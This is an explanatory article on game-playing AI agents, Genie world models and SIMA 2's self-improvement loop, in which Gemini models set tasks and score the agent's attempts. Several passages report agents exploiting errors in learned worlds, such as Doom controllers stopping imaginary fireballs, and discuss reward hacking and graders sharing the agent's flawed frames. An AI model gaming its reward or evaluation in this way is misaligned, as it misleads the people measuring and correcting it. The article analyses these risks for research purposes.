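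Lumine can play for much longer than the tasks in SIMA 2's tests last. It finished the first act of the game's story, which its reasoning data covered, in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 minutes for new players and 53 for experts. The next two acts, which the data did not cover, took it 4.7 hours, compared with 3.6 for experts.

Tan and colleagues then tried Lumine in other games without further training. It completed the opening missions of Wuthering Waves in 107 minutes, close to the 101 minutes that new players took on average. In Honkai: Star Rail, it took seven hours to finish a chapter that new players finished in 4.7 hours. The human averages are rough because they come from five people who played in different ways.

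This is impressive for an agent trained on only one game, and raises the question of whether an agent needs as many training games as SIMA had. But Wuthering Waves has similar controls and combat to Genshin Impact, and Lumine did worse in games less like it. In Star Rail, it kept trying to jump across gaps, although the game has no jumping. It couldn't complete longer tasks in Black Myth: Wukong, which has realistic graphics and much harder fights.

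Story missions also help the player in ways that SIMA's tests often don't. Genshin Impact shows a golden marker in the direction of the next goal, and Lumine relied on it heavily. During one mission, Lumine accidentally turned the marker off and wandered for about two hours before turning it back on. Lumine keeps only about four seconds of recent play and its earlier written reasoning in view, and it sometimes abandoned a detour because it had forgotten that the direct route was blocked.

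Game-TARS used far more data, including over 20,000 hours of recorded play from many games. On more than 800 Minecraft tasks, it succeeded on 72% of those that involved exploring and handling objects, 66% of the combat tasks and 55% of those that used menus. These figures can't be compared with SIMA 2's 26 categories out of 50, because the tasks were different and Game-TARS appears to have trained on recordings of Minecraft.

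*Game-TARS* provides further evidence for the idea behind SIMA. Adding data from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding other kinds of material raised it to 72%. The gain is consistent with the first SIMA's advantage over agents trained on one game each.

The ByteDance researchers also found one reason copying people can go wrong. In their recordings, more than 90% of actions repeated the one before, because players hold down the same key for a while. A model could therefore predict most actions correctly by always repeating the previous one. When the researchers gave repeated actions less weight in training, the model's overall accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on actions that weren't repeats rose from 12% to 39%, and it succeeded more often in combat. This may help explain why the first SIMA's prediction accuracy was such a poor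 measure of how well it played.

Game-TARS also did well in web games it had never seen, beating the best of at least four new players in two of the four games. But the researchers paused the games while the agent computed, and counted its best result from at least five attempts. SIMA 2 and Lumine had to act while the game kept running.

Four agents of a different kind finished Minecraft in 2026. Maxence Faldor, Satinder Singh and Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind published an account of the run on 15 October, as reported in CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana*. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest frontier model, and took 27 hours and 14 minutes to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, without receiving instructions during the run.

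These agents wrote short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, Mineflayer gave them the locations of blocks and creatures, and an added component planned their routes. The agents received the results as text. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a starting area in World of Warcraft, also without screenshots.

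Controlling the game through programs gives a slow model time to reason. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) reports that each program in the Minecraft run lasted 33.5 seconds on average, and that the agents had code running only about 40% of the time. They spent the rest reading results and deciding what to do next. They also kept shared notes about tricks and mistakes, which gave them a much longer memory than SIMA 2's.

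The run suggests that Gemini models can now follow a plan for more than a day, though it was a single run on the Easy setting and the agents died 605 times. It does not show that the models could have played from the screen, as SIMA 2 does.

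## What is a generated world, and can an agent learn in one?

SIMA 2 learned to play in games that run on game engines, which are programs that keep track of a world and draw it on the screen. In a world generated by Genie 3, a neural network takes the place of the engine and generates each frame from the frames and actions that came before it. The world looks much the same to the agent, since frames still appear in response to key presses.

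If the network generating the world responds wrongly to an action, the agent can learn the wrong lesson or even learn to exploit the mistake. There is good evidence that agents can learn useful skills inside a learned model of one game or one robot. It is much less certain that a general model like Genie is accurate enough for agents to learn skills that work elsewhere.

### Frames instead of objects

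Suppose a house in a game has a wooden door. The game engine stores a record of the door's position, shape and state (open or closed). When the player presses the right key near the door, a rule changes the state to open, and the engine draws the result. If the player walks away, the engine stops drawing the door but keeps the record.

A world model like Genie keeps no such record. It has learned from video to predict the next frame:

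p(next frame | past frames, action)

Researchers call this a transition function because it describes how a world changes from one moment to the next. A game engine has one too, but programmers wrote its rules. The learned version gives probabilities because the past rarely determines what comes next. A player turning a corner for the first time might find a wall, a street or a dog. The model generates one likely frame, adds it to the history and repeats this with the next key press.

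At Genie 3's 24 frames per second, a minute of exploration takes 1,440 of these predictions. Each mistake becomes part of the history used to predict the next frame, so mistakes tend to accumulate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider generating a world frame by frame harder than generating a whole video at once. They write that Genie 3's worlds are far more dynamic than those made by methods that store an explicit 3D model of a scene, though such a model helps keep walls in place.

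Suppose the agent opens the door, goes to fetch wood and comes back. In a generated world, only the earlier frames show that the agent left the door open. If those frames are too old for the model to use, it will generate a plausible door, which may well be closed.

A generated world that changes things while the agent isn't looking gives it bad training data. In an ordinary game, opening the door before fetching the wood always saves time on the way back. If the door has closed itself half the time when the agent returns, training will favour this plan less, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The agent may also learn tricks that work nowhere else, such as looking away from a locked door because it is sometimes open when the agent looks back.

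Early generated worlds had errors of this kind. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft from Decart and Etched, generated each frame from the previous one. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that whenever a player looked straight up or down, Oasis lost the player's location and created a new world. An agent told to find water there could have repeatedly looked down and back up until a lake appeared.

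### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

To learn what actions do, a world model normally needs recordings that pair each frame with an action. SIMA's recordings include the actions, but most gameplay video on the internet doesn't show which keys the player pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way to infer the missing actions from 30,000 hours of video of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges.

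Two networks were trained together. The first takes the past frames and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes. The second receives only the past frames and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. It can already predict that a cloud will keep drifting, so the code is most useful for conveying what the past frames don't reveal, such as whether the character jumped. Eight codes are too few to convey the whole picture, so the first network has to use the same code for similar changes in many different scenes.

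After training, a person rather than the first network chooses a code, and Genie generates the next frame. Nobody labelled the codes, so players had to try them to discover which one made the character jump.

Bruce and colleagues also tested whether the codes could help train an agent. They used the codes to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, another platform game, and trained a policy to predict the next code. With only about 200 examples linking codes to real controls, this policy matched one trained on the real actions throughout. Genie itself was a poor place for an agent to practise, though, because it generated only about one frame per second.

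Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 in December 2024. It turned a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse, the same controls SIMA uses. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), Genie 2's memory lasted about ten seconds, and it didn't run in real time.

Genie 3 solved the speed problem and let users change a world by typing. A trainer could start a storm or slam a door to see how an agent copes with surprises, but the agent cannot necessarily make these changes itself. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list agents' narrow range of actions as a limitation, along with poor simulation of interactions between several agents.

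Reports give different figures for how long a Genie 3 world stays consistent, largely because they measure different things. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that the worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* applies the one-minute figure to changes that result from specific interactions. A street may therefore still look the same after three minutes, while a door that the agent opened at the start may be closed again.

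Project Genie, the public prototype, limited each session to 60 seconds, although Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already said the model could keep going for a few minutes. In November 2026, Google raised the session limit to three minutes, as it announced in *Genie 4 is now available*.

Genie 4 adds sound, including characters who talk, and has better physics and more natural human movement. Reports of its time limits differ. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for two minutes at most, twice as long as its predecessor could. That comparison makes sense only if it refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory. But DeepMind's model page gives about one minute of continuous interaction for Genie 4, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Google recommends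 Genie 3 to people who want longer runs, so Genie 4 seems to offer better worlds for a shorter time.

A few minutes is enough time to walk to a landmark or perform most of the short skills that SIMA practised in games, but not to finish a story mission like the one that took ByteDance's Lumine agent 56 minutes. Linking several generated worlds, as Project Genie now allows, makes the journey longer but doesn't by itself preserve what the agent did in the first world.

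### SIMA 2's first steps in Genie 3

Before training SIMA 2 in generated worlds, the SIMA Team tested whether it could act in them. In this zero-shot test, the agent had experience only with video games and research environments. The team used Genie 3 to create photorealistic city scenes and natural landscapes, and gave the agent instructions, mostly to go to a particular place or object.

SIMA 2 reached points of interest in a wide range of these scenes. This goes beyond what it had done in games, where trees and houses look drawn and familiar menus surround the picture. The scenes were also newly generated, so the agent could not have seen those exact places in training. It probably benefited from Gemini, which had learned from many ordinary photographs before it was trained to play.

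The team judged the agent's behavior qualitatively and reported no success rate or comparison with the first SIMA or with a person. The published examples show that SIMA 2 can find its way in such scenes, but not how often it gets lost.

Testing the agent on navigation also made the test easier. To walk towards a visible building, the agent must recognise it and keep it in view, which depends little on the world's memory. Building a campfire, by contrast, would require the collected wood to remain collected. Genie 3's narrow range of actions allows few such tasks anyway.

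The SIMA Team later also trained the agent in Genie 3 worlds. This raised a problem researchers had met years earlier in much simpler worlds.

### When an agent learns to cheat its world

The SIMA Team traces the idea of practising inside a learned model to work by Richard Sutton in 1990, but the early models did not generate anything like a 3D view. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a level of the shooting game Doom. In that level, the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

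Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts with random actions. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player had died. A small controller practised dodging in these predictions, and the researchers then tested it in the real game.

Some controllers learned to cheat by moving in ways that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. The same movements had no such effect in the real game.

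The researchers could make the model's predictions more or less random with a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produced the most likely next moment, and its monsters often failed to shoot. At a higher temperature, the model was less predictable and so harder to exploit. The table gives average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
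|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that scored best in the learned model did worst in the real game, where random actions scored 210. The controller that did best in the real game had trained in a world harder than the original.

An agent can fail this way without intending to cheat. A policy's score in the learned model equals its real-world score plus an error, which can be positive or negative. Suppose one policy would score 60 in the real world and also scores 60 in the model, while another would score 20 but gains 50 from an error in the model. Training will select the second policy because it scores 70 in the model. The more strongly training optimizes for the score, the more likely it is to find such errors.

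SIMA 2 would have less chance to exploit such errors than Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which could read the predicting network's internal state. That access made the model easier to manipulate, and SIMA 2 receives only the frames. But some errors can be exploited without internal access, as when a player stares at the ground in Oasis.

### The Dreamer agents

One way to limit this problem is to return to the real environment often. In *Dream to Control* (2020), Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns a model from its own experience and practises by imagining sequences of only 15 steps. It then acts in the real environment and uses the new recordings to correct the model. If a trick that worked in imagination fails in reality, the failure becomes part of the training data. Short sequences also leave fewer steps over which errors can accumulate.

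The third version, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human play to copy. Reaching a diamond takes a long series of steps, including making several tools.

Unlike earlier Dreamer agents, Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also predicted its rewards.

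In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone. This result is strong evidence that an agent can learn inside a generated world and use what it has learned outside it.

The researchers also had people try 16 tasks, such as placing blocks or crafting, inside the world model, and they completed 14. This is a useful test because a person who knows Minecraft will notice when the generated world breaks the game's rules.

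Dreamer 4 had several advantages over SIMA 2 in Genie 3. Its model covered only Minecraft, recordings of people playing the game were available, and the agent could take its final test in the real game. Genie 3 can generate a far wider range of places, so an agent may train in a place that has no real version to test it in.

### Nothing to check against

Ha and Schmidhuber discovered the cheating because they could test their controller in Doom itself. A sweet shop that Genie 3 generates has no original, so if its shelves change position while the agent isn't looking, there is nothing to check them against.

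TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes a version of this objection, warning that an AI learning from inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. The Doom experiment had produced a measured example of this eight years earlier.

Checking whether the agent has completed its task is also difficult. The on-screen messages that help in commercial games are of little use here, because Genie 3 often produces legible text only when it is included in the world's description. A person or another model therefore has to judge the video.

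This difficulty remains with Genie 4. According to Mynavi News, Google DeepMind has shown it working with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which watches the frames, divides a goal into steps and decides whether each step succeeded. Gemini therefore judges success from the same generated frames that the agent receives. If an error in the world model makes an apple appear in the agent's hand, Gemini may count the step as a success because the frame shows the agent holding an apple.

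How much a generated world's instability matters depends on the task. "Go to the red mushroom" can be a fair exercise even in a slightly unstable forest, since the agent only has to recognise the mushroom and walk to it. "Bring back three logs" is riskier because the logs must persist consistently for the agent to succeed. The Doom results suggest that a world doesn't need to be exact, as long as its errors are hard for the agent to predict and exploit.

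Even when researchers can't check a generated world itself, they can check an agent's skills outside it, for example by training the agent in Genie 3 and then measuring whether it has improved in an ordinary game. The tests that the SIMA Team describes for its Genie 3 training experiment took place in other Genie 3 worlds instead. Those tests could show that the agent had learned something more general than the layout of one street, but an error common to all Genie 3 worlds would affect both the training and the tests.

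### Would the skills carry over to robots?

The SIMA Team calls the zero-shot test a proof of concept that training in simulated worlds can generalise to more realistic ones, "eventually possibly even the physical world". The team suggests that the agent might one day control a robot through a keyboard and mouse.

The test supports part of this idea. A robot in a real street must recognise doors and cars from camera images, and SIMA 2 did something similar in photorealistic scenes. But realistic pictures don't make the actions realistic. Holding down W moves a game character forward smoothly, while a walking robot has to keep its balance on loose gravel. The robot also has to use the right amount of force to pick up a cup, which neither the pictures nor the key presses convey.

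Google DeepMind's experiment with Genie 4 and Gemini Robotics, its family of models for controlling robots, is more relevant but provides little evidence of transfer. Gemini 4 Argon divided a task into steps and sent them to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation ran. In the demonstration, the two models simulated Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot, playing draughts.

Genie 4 can generate a video of a hand moving a piece from a caption that describes the robot's move. The difficult part for a real robot is choosing motor commands that bring its fingers to the piece without knocking over the others. The published descriptions of the experiment do not mention a real Apollo playing afterwards, or a robot policy that improved by practising in the simulation.

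*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that robots can benefit from learned worlds. It used the Dreamer method on real robots. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. The robot practised in its learned model, but it also kept moving in the real world, and data from those movements corrected the model's mistakes.

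In the more recent *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language-action model that could already control a robot arm. They trained a world model on recordings from that type of arm and used it to generate imagined attempts at new instructions. Training the original model further on the successful attempts raised the arm's average success rate in the real world from 38.7% to 83.4%. The SIMA Team hopes for something similar on a larger scale.

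Generated worlds can also help researchers test robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a model based on Veo, Google's video generator, to predict which of eight policies would work best. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot and found that the model ranked the policies well. A model can rank policies correctly and still be unsuitable for training them, because training favors behavior that exploits the model's errors.

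In all three projects, the researchers could compare the learned world with a real robot. The two models used on robot arms had also trained on recordings of robots at work. Companies may need to adapt Genie in a similar way. In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo used Genie 3 to build a world model for simulating driving, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

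## How does the SIMA 2 self-improvement loop work?

The SIMA Team ran the loop in ASKA, a Viking game it had excluded from the agent's earlier training, and in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 started with the skills it had learned in other games, but its reward was now a Gemini model's estimate instead of a fixed check.

### One task, from start to finish

The full loop has seven steps:

1. The running game shows the current scene.
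2. The task setter proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
3. The agent attempts it with the keyboard and mouse.
4. The reward model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100.
5. The trajectory and its score join a dataset of the agent's attempts.
6. Once the dataset is large enough, the developers retrain the agent on it.
7. The retrained agent goes back to step 1.

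"Extinguish the campfire" is one of the tasks SIMA 2 learned in ASKA. It came from a fixed list, but suppose the task setter had proposed it while the agent was standing in a camp, a few metres from a burning fire. The task would suit that situation because the agent could reach the fire. In an empty forest, nearly every attempt would fail, and the agent would have little to learn from.

Suppose the agent makes three attempts to put out a fire. In the first, it walks to the fire and stands there. In the second, it wanders into a shelter, then comes back and puts the fire out. In the third, it walks straight to the fire and puts it out. The reward model might give these attempts 15, 60 and 90. These scores are invented, but they reflect the SIMA Team's aim of rewarding the agent for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

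The same version of the agent makes all three attempts, and it learns only when it is retrained in step 6. If the retraining works, the next version will put out the fire more often and take fewer detours.

### Choosing what to practise

The task setter is a Gemini model prompted to write achievable instructions. The researchers can edit the prompt to change what the agent practises, and therefore what ends up in the dataset. For example, if the prompt emphasises crafting, the agent will spend more time in crafting menus.

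Because the task setter runs alongside the agent in a live game, it can also change the task in response to events during an episode, which a list written in advance can't do. For example, if night falls while the agent is gathering berries, the task setter could change the task to sleeping in the shelter.

The task setter can also receive the agent's evaluation results and propose more tasks that use skills the agent is weak in. SIMA 2 initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite different from the menus in its training games. The SIMA Team reports that the agent eventually learned to use it after the task setter focused its tasks on this skill.

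The reward model produces these evaluation results, so a scoring error can harm both the agent's training and the choice of new tasks. If the reward model passes crafting attempts that failed, the agent may learn from them as successes, and the task setter may propose fewer crafting tasks.

The SIMA Team adds that the task setter can track the agent's performance within an episode and favour tasks that are interesting and likely to teach it something. This idea comes partly from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). Jeff Clune, who co-wrote *OMNI*, later worked on SIMA 2.

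Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from wasting time on trivial variations. An agent that can collect one piece of wood could practise collecting two, then three, then four. It might improve at each task while learning almost nothing new.

Their program first looked for tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. It kept two running averages of the success rate, one slower to react than the other, and favoured tasks where the two were far apart. When the agent always failed or always completed a task, the averages were the same and the program rarely chose that task. A language model then received a list of what the agent could already do and judged which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. The program multiplied the weight of every task the model judged boring by 0.001, so the agent almost never practised it.

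The researchers tested this in Crafter, a simple 2D imitation of Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a small grid world where the agent moves objects and opens doors. In Crafter, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that they treated as impossible. They also tried a version in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D kitchen, where GPT-4 invented the tasks instead of choosing from a list. The table shows how many tasks the agent typically learned.

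| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in the kitchen.

The Crafter result is good evidence that a language model can recognise pointless repetition. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and made the boring ones mostly by changing a number. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the researchers tested each method only on tasks it had already tried. The other two methods added randomly generated tasks, many very hard, so GPT-4's advantage may have come largely from proposing easier ones.

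In the kitchen, GPT-4 also wrote a short program to check each task. For "Slice the potato with the knife", the program checked whether the simulation listed the potato as sliced. ASKA doesn't provide this kind of information, so SIMA 2 needed another way to judge success.

In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed tasks in Minecraft and judged the results. It chose each task based on a text description of the agent's health, position, inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. The prompt called for varied tasks that were not too hard. GPT-4 then wrote a program to carry out the task through Mineflayer, a library that the Gemini agents also used to finish Minecraft in 2026.

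A separate copy of GPT-4 checked whether the program had worked and, if not, suggested what to change. Voyager moved on to another task after four failed rounds. It saved successful programs in a library and could reuse them in later ones, so a program for making sticks could help it make a shovel. Voyager improved by adding to this library, while GPT-4 did not change. SIMA 2 instead learns by changing the model that plays.

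Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, though it did so in only one of three runs. Wang and colleagues had adapted the other agents from methods designed for text tasks, which may have made them easier to beat. When the researchers removed Voyager's parts one at a time, they found that automatic task selection was crucial to its steady progress.

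Judging success was easier for GPT-4 than it is for SIMA 2's reward model, which has only the video. If the task was to collect wood, for example, GPT-4 could read the amount of wood in the inventory.

### Turning a video into a score

The SIMA Team wanted a reward function that could score any task, which it calls a universal reward function. The team uses a Gemini model as the reward model and gives it a video of the agent's attempt and a written rubric. The rubric covers several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it.

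Directness matters because an agent that presses every key near the campfire may put the fire out by accident. The rubric can score this attempt lower than a deliberate one, so the agent still has a reason to improve once it can complete the task.

The researchers calibrated the scores using human preference pairs, in which a person compares two videos of attempts at the same task and chooses the better one. They adjusted the reward model's prompt so that its scores agreed with these choices on a small set of trajectories. For example, if people preferred the direct campfire attempt but the model scored the wandering one higher, the researchers might change the prompt to put more emphasis on unnecessary actions.

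The SIMA Team describes calibrating the rubric only with preference pairs, which show which of two attempts is better but not what score should count as success. If the reward model added ten points to every score, it would still rank every pair in the same order, but some failures would then pass the threshold of 50. The team also collected human judgements of whether individual attempts had succeeded, which could be used to check the threshold.

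Google DeepMind had already tested a simpler version of this idea. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Several of these researchers later worked on SIMA 2. Their method compared the current picture *o* with the agent's goal *g* and with other possible goals *g′*:

p(*g* | *o*) = exp(sim(*o*, *g*) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(*o*, *g′*) / τ)

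Here sim is CLIP's measure of the match, τ controls how strongly the best match stands out, and the sum includes every goal being compared. The agent received a reward of 1 if the result passed a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, if the goal was to open the calculator on a phone, the screen had to match "calculator" much better than "clock" or "Gmail".

Baumli and colleagues trained agents in this way to find and move objects in Playhouse, one of SIMA's research environments, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The agents started with random actions and learned only from CLIP's rewards. The true rewards, which the researchers recorded separately, rose along with CLIP's, although a systematic gap remained.

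They saw no reward hacking, where the true reward would have fallen while CLIP's reward kept rising. This is encouraging, but it applies only to the amount of training they did, and an agent that trains for longer has more chances to find mistakes in its reward model. Zhang and colleagues expected the same problem with models that judge which tasks are interesting, and suggested updating those models with new human feedback.

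Larger versions of CLIP gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents. Prompt wording also mattered. On Android, descriptions such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than commands such as "Open [TASK]", perhaps because CLIP had learned from captions that describe pictures. Because small wording changes can affect what an agent learns, it makes sense that the SIMA Team calibrated its prompt against human choices.

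### A robot that predicts its own progress

A reward for the whole attempt doesn't show which actions helped. If the agent takes a wrong turn and then puts out the fire, the single score covers both the mistake and the recovery. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid et al., 2025) introduces a way to reward robots for each step.

They trained a vision-language model on recordings of robots at work. It learned to choose actions and also to predict how many steps remained before the robot would reach its goal. If *d* is the predicted number of steps, the reward for an action is:

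reward = *d* before the action − *d* after the action

Suppose a robot is about to insert a peg into a socket and the model predicts that 10 steps remain. If the robot drops the peg and the prediction rises to 40, the reward is −30. The system treats the task as complete when the prediction falls almost to zero.

The researchers froze one copy of the model to calculate rewards and trained another to act. For each action, they added up the later rewards, giving less weight to those further in the future. They then adjusted the policy to increase *R* · log π(*a* | *o*, *g*), where *R* is this weighted total. This makes an action more likely if progress followed it and less likely if setbacks did. After each round of training, the researchers discarded the old attempts and collected new ones.

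In one experiment, real robots practised pushing one block to another. Their success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%, whether they had first learned from 20% or 80% of the human recordings. They made only about 3% as many practice attempts as there were human attempts at this kind of task in the full dataset. The robots then practised pushing a banana, which did not appear in their recordings. Their success rate rose from about 63% to 85% in about eight hours, and they learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips so that it wouldn't spin.

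This is stronger evidence than the CLIP experiments gave that a learned reward can teach physical skills, since the robots had to succeed in the real world. But Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could peak and then fall if training continued. They had no task setter, so people still decided what kind of task the robots should practise. SIMA 2 combines a learned reward with automatic task selection, although its published description leaves out much of the detail they provide.

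### What people still supply

In the announcement, the SIMA Team wrote that SIMA 2 improves "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This is fair as a description of the agent's practice in ASKA, but the loop as a whole still depends on people in several ways:

- People recorded most of the gameplay that SIMA 2 learned from before it entered ASKA. The agent could already walk, use tools and follow instructions when the loop began.
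- Contractors suggested most of the tasks for its earlier reinforcement learning, which used fixed checks.
- People compared pairs of videos to calibrate the reward model.
- Researchers wrote the prompts for the task setter and the reward model. They also decided which skills the task setter should emphasise.
- The researchers chose the environments. In the Genie 3 experiment, they also decided which worlds to use for training and which to keep for testing.
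- People supplied the fixed list of tasks for the first ASKA experiment.

Experienced players also recorded attempts at the ASKA tasks, and people gave the improved agent instructions as it progressed through the game. The team used both for evaluation and does not describe using either for training.

With this loop, people don't have to demonstrate each new skill, which saves them a lot of time recording and labelling play. But the agent depends heavily on earlier human work to be able to practise alone.

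### What the published description leaves out

The most important missing detail is the update rule, which determines how a score changes the agent. The SIMA Team writes only that it trained the agent on the agent's own scored experience, and many rules fit that description. Most of the obvious ones increase a sum of *w* · log π(*a* | *o*, *g*), where the weight *w* depends on the attempt's score. The table shows three possible choices of *w* for the invented campfire attempts.

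| Possible rule | Stands by the fire (15) | Wanders, then puts it out (60) | Puts it out directly (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy only successes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy in proportion to the score | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Compare with the average score of 55 | −40 | +5 | +35 |

If the agent copies only its successful attempts, it learns as much from one that wanders before succeeding as from one that goes straight to the goal. Copying attempts in proportion to their scores favours the direct one, but the agent still learns a little from the low-scoring attempt in which it stands by the fire. Comparing each attempt's score with the average makes the agent less likely to stand there. SIMA 2's earlier training with fixed checks used online reinforcement learning, but the team doesn't specify whether the self-improvement loop did too.

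For the same reason, it is unclear what happened to failed attempts. The announcement mentions improvement on "previously failed tasks", so the agent later succeeded at tasks it had once failed, but it may not have learned from the failures themselves. The developers could have discarded the failed attempts, used them as examples of what to avoid, or relabeled them. For instance, an attempt to reach the campfire that ended at a rain collector could become a good example of "Go closer to the rain collector". Ghasemipour and colleagues describe an earlier robot agent, RoboCat, that reused its attempts in this way.

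The team also doesn't state whether each round of training started from the latest agent or the original SIMA 2, or how the reward model scored a video if the task setter changed the instruction halfway through. It omits the wording of the two prompts, the number of preference pairs, and how often the reward model's scores matched those preferences. Without these details, other researchers could build a similar loop but not repeat the experiment.

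The team also doesn't report how many attempts the agent made, how many hours it played or how many processors it used. The earlier projects give at least some of these figures. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran each of their block-pushing experiments for about 20 hours on three or four robot stations. Zhang and colleagues trained each Crafter agent for 100 million steps, which took about 33 hours on one graphics processor.

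The cost matters because the loop is supposed to replace human demonstrations. It runs a commercial game and up to three Gemini models, then retrains one of them. The loop could be a practical way to teach an agent in many new games if the agent needs only a few dozen attempts to learn a task like putting out a campfire, but if it needs thousands, paying someone to demonstrate the task might be cheaper.

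## What did the loop achieve, and how far can its scores be trusted?

The SIMA Team describes three experiments with the loop. SIMA 2 practised a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, then tasks chosen by the task setter in the same game, and finally tasks in worlds that Genie 3 generated. The agent improved each time. But on the fixed list, and apparently in the Genie 3 worlds too, a Gemini reward model both trained the agent and measured its progress. The task-setter run gives more independent evidence, because the retrained agent built a shelter, and ASKA's own rules determine whether a shelter exists.

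### Practising a fixed list in ASKA

The team first left out the task setter to test whether scoring and retraining alone could improve the agent. People supplied a list of tasks, such as gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter, walking to the raw food silo and opening the workshop hut's menu. Over several rounds, SIMA 2 attempted the tasks, trained on its scored attempts and tried again.

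At first, SIMA 2 reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Later versions scored above 50 on all of them. The agent learned to find a rain collector, an object it had not known before, and to put out a campfire.

For comparison, the team recorded people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. The agent's average score eventually passed theirs, although on some tasks it only came close.

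This doesn't mean that SIMA 2 plays ASKA better than experienced people. The tasks were short, and the rubric favours attempts without unnecessary actions. A player who stops to look at a deer on the way to the berries may score lower than an agent that walks straight to the bush, despite having done nothing wrong. The agent had also trained to raise this score, which the players presumably had not.

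An average score is also different from a success rate. If half of the agent's attempts at a task scored 90 and the other half scored 20, the average would be 55, and the task would count as a success even though the agent failed it half the time. The team doesn't state how many attempts it averaged for each task.

The paper also doesn't describe any separate test tasks for this experiment. The result therefore measures how much the agent learned about tasks it had practised, which was the purpose of fixing the list. It doesn't show whether the agent could do anything else in ASKA.

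### Building a shelter

In the second experiment, the task setter chose what the agent would practise, concentrating on gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. Afterwards, a person gave the agent step-by-step instructions to see how far it could get.

The team measured progress along ASKA's technology tree, the order in which tools and buildings unlock other things. The team's diagram shows the fewest steps from starting a new game to summoning a first villager, a central part of ASKA. The retrained agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the first SIMA or the initial SIMA 2. The shelter is the furthest point the team mentions, so the agent probably didn't summon a villager.

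This is the best evidence that the loop taught the agent real skills. A reward model might score a half-built shelter as finished, but the shelter would still be incomplete in the game. The steps also depend on each other, so an agent that had only learned to look as if it was gathering wood would have none to build with.

The person giving the instructions could still have affected the result. Someone who has watched an agent struggle with a menu may word the next instruction more helpfully, and the team doesn't say whether all the agents received the same instructions. It also doesn't say how many times each agent played, so we can't tell how reliably the retrained agent builds the shelter.

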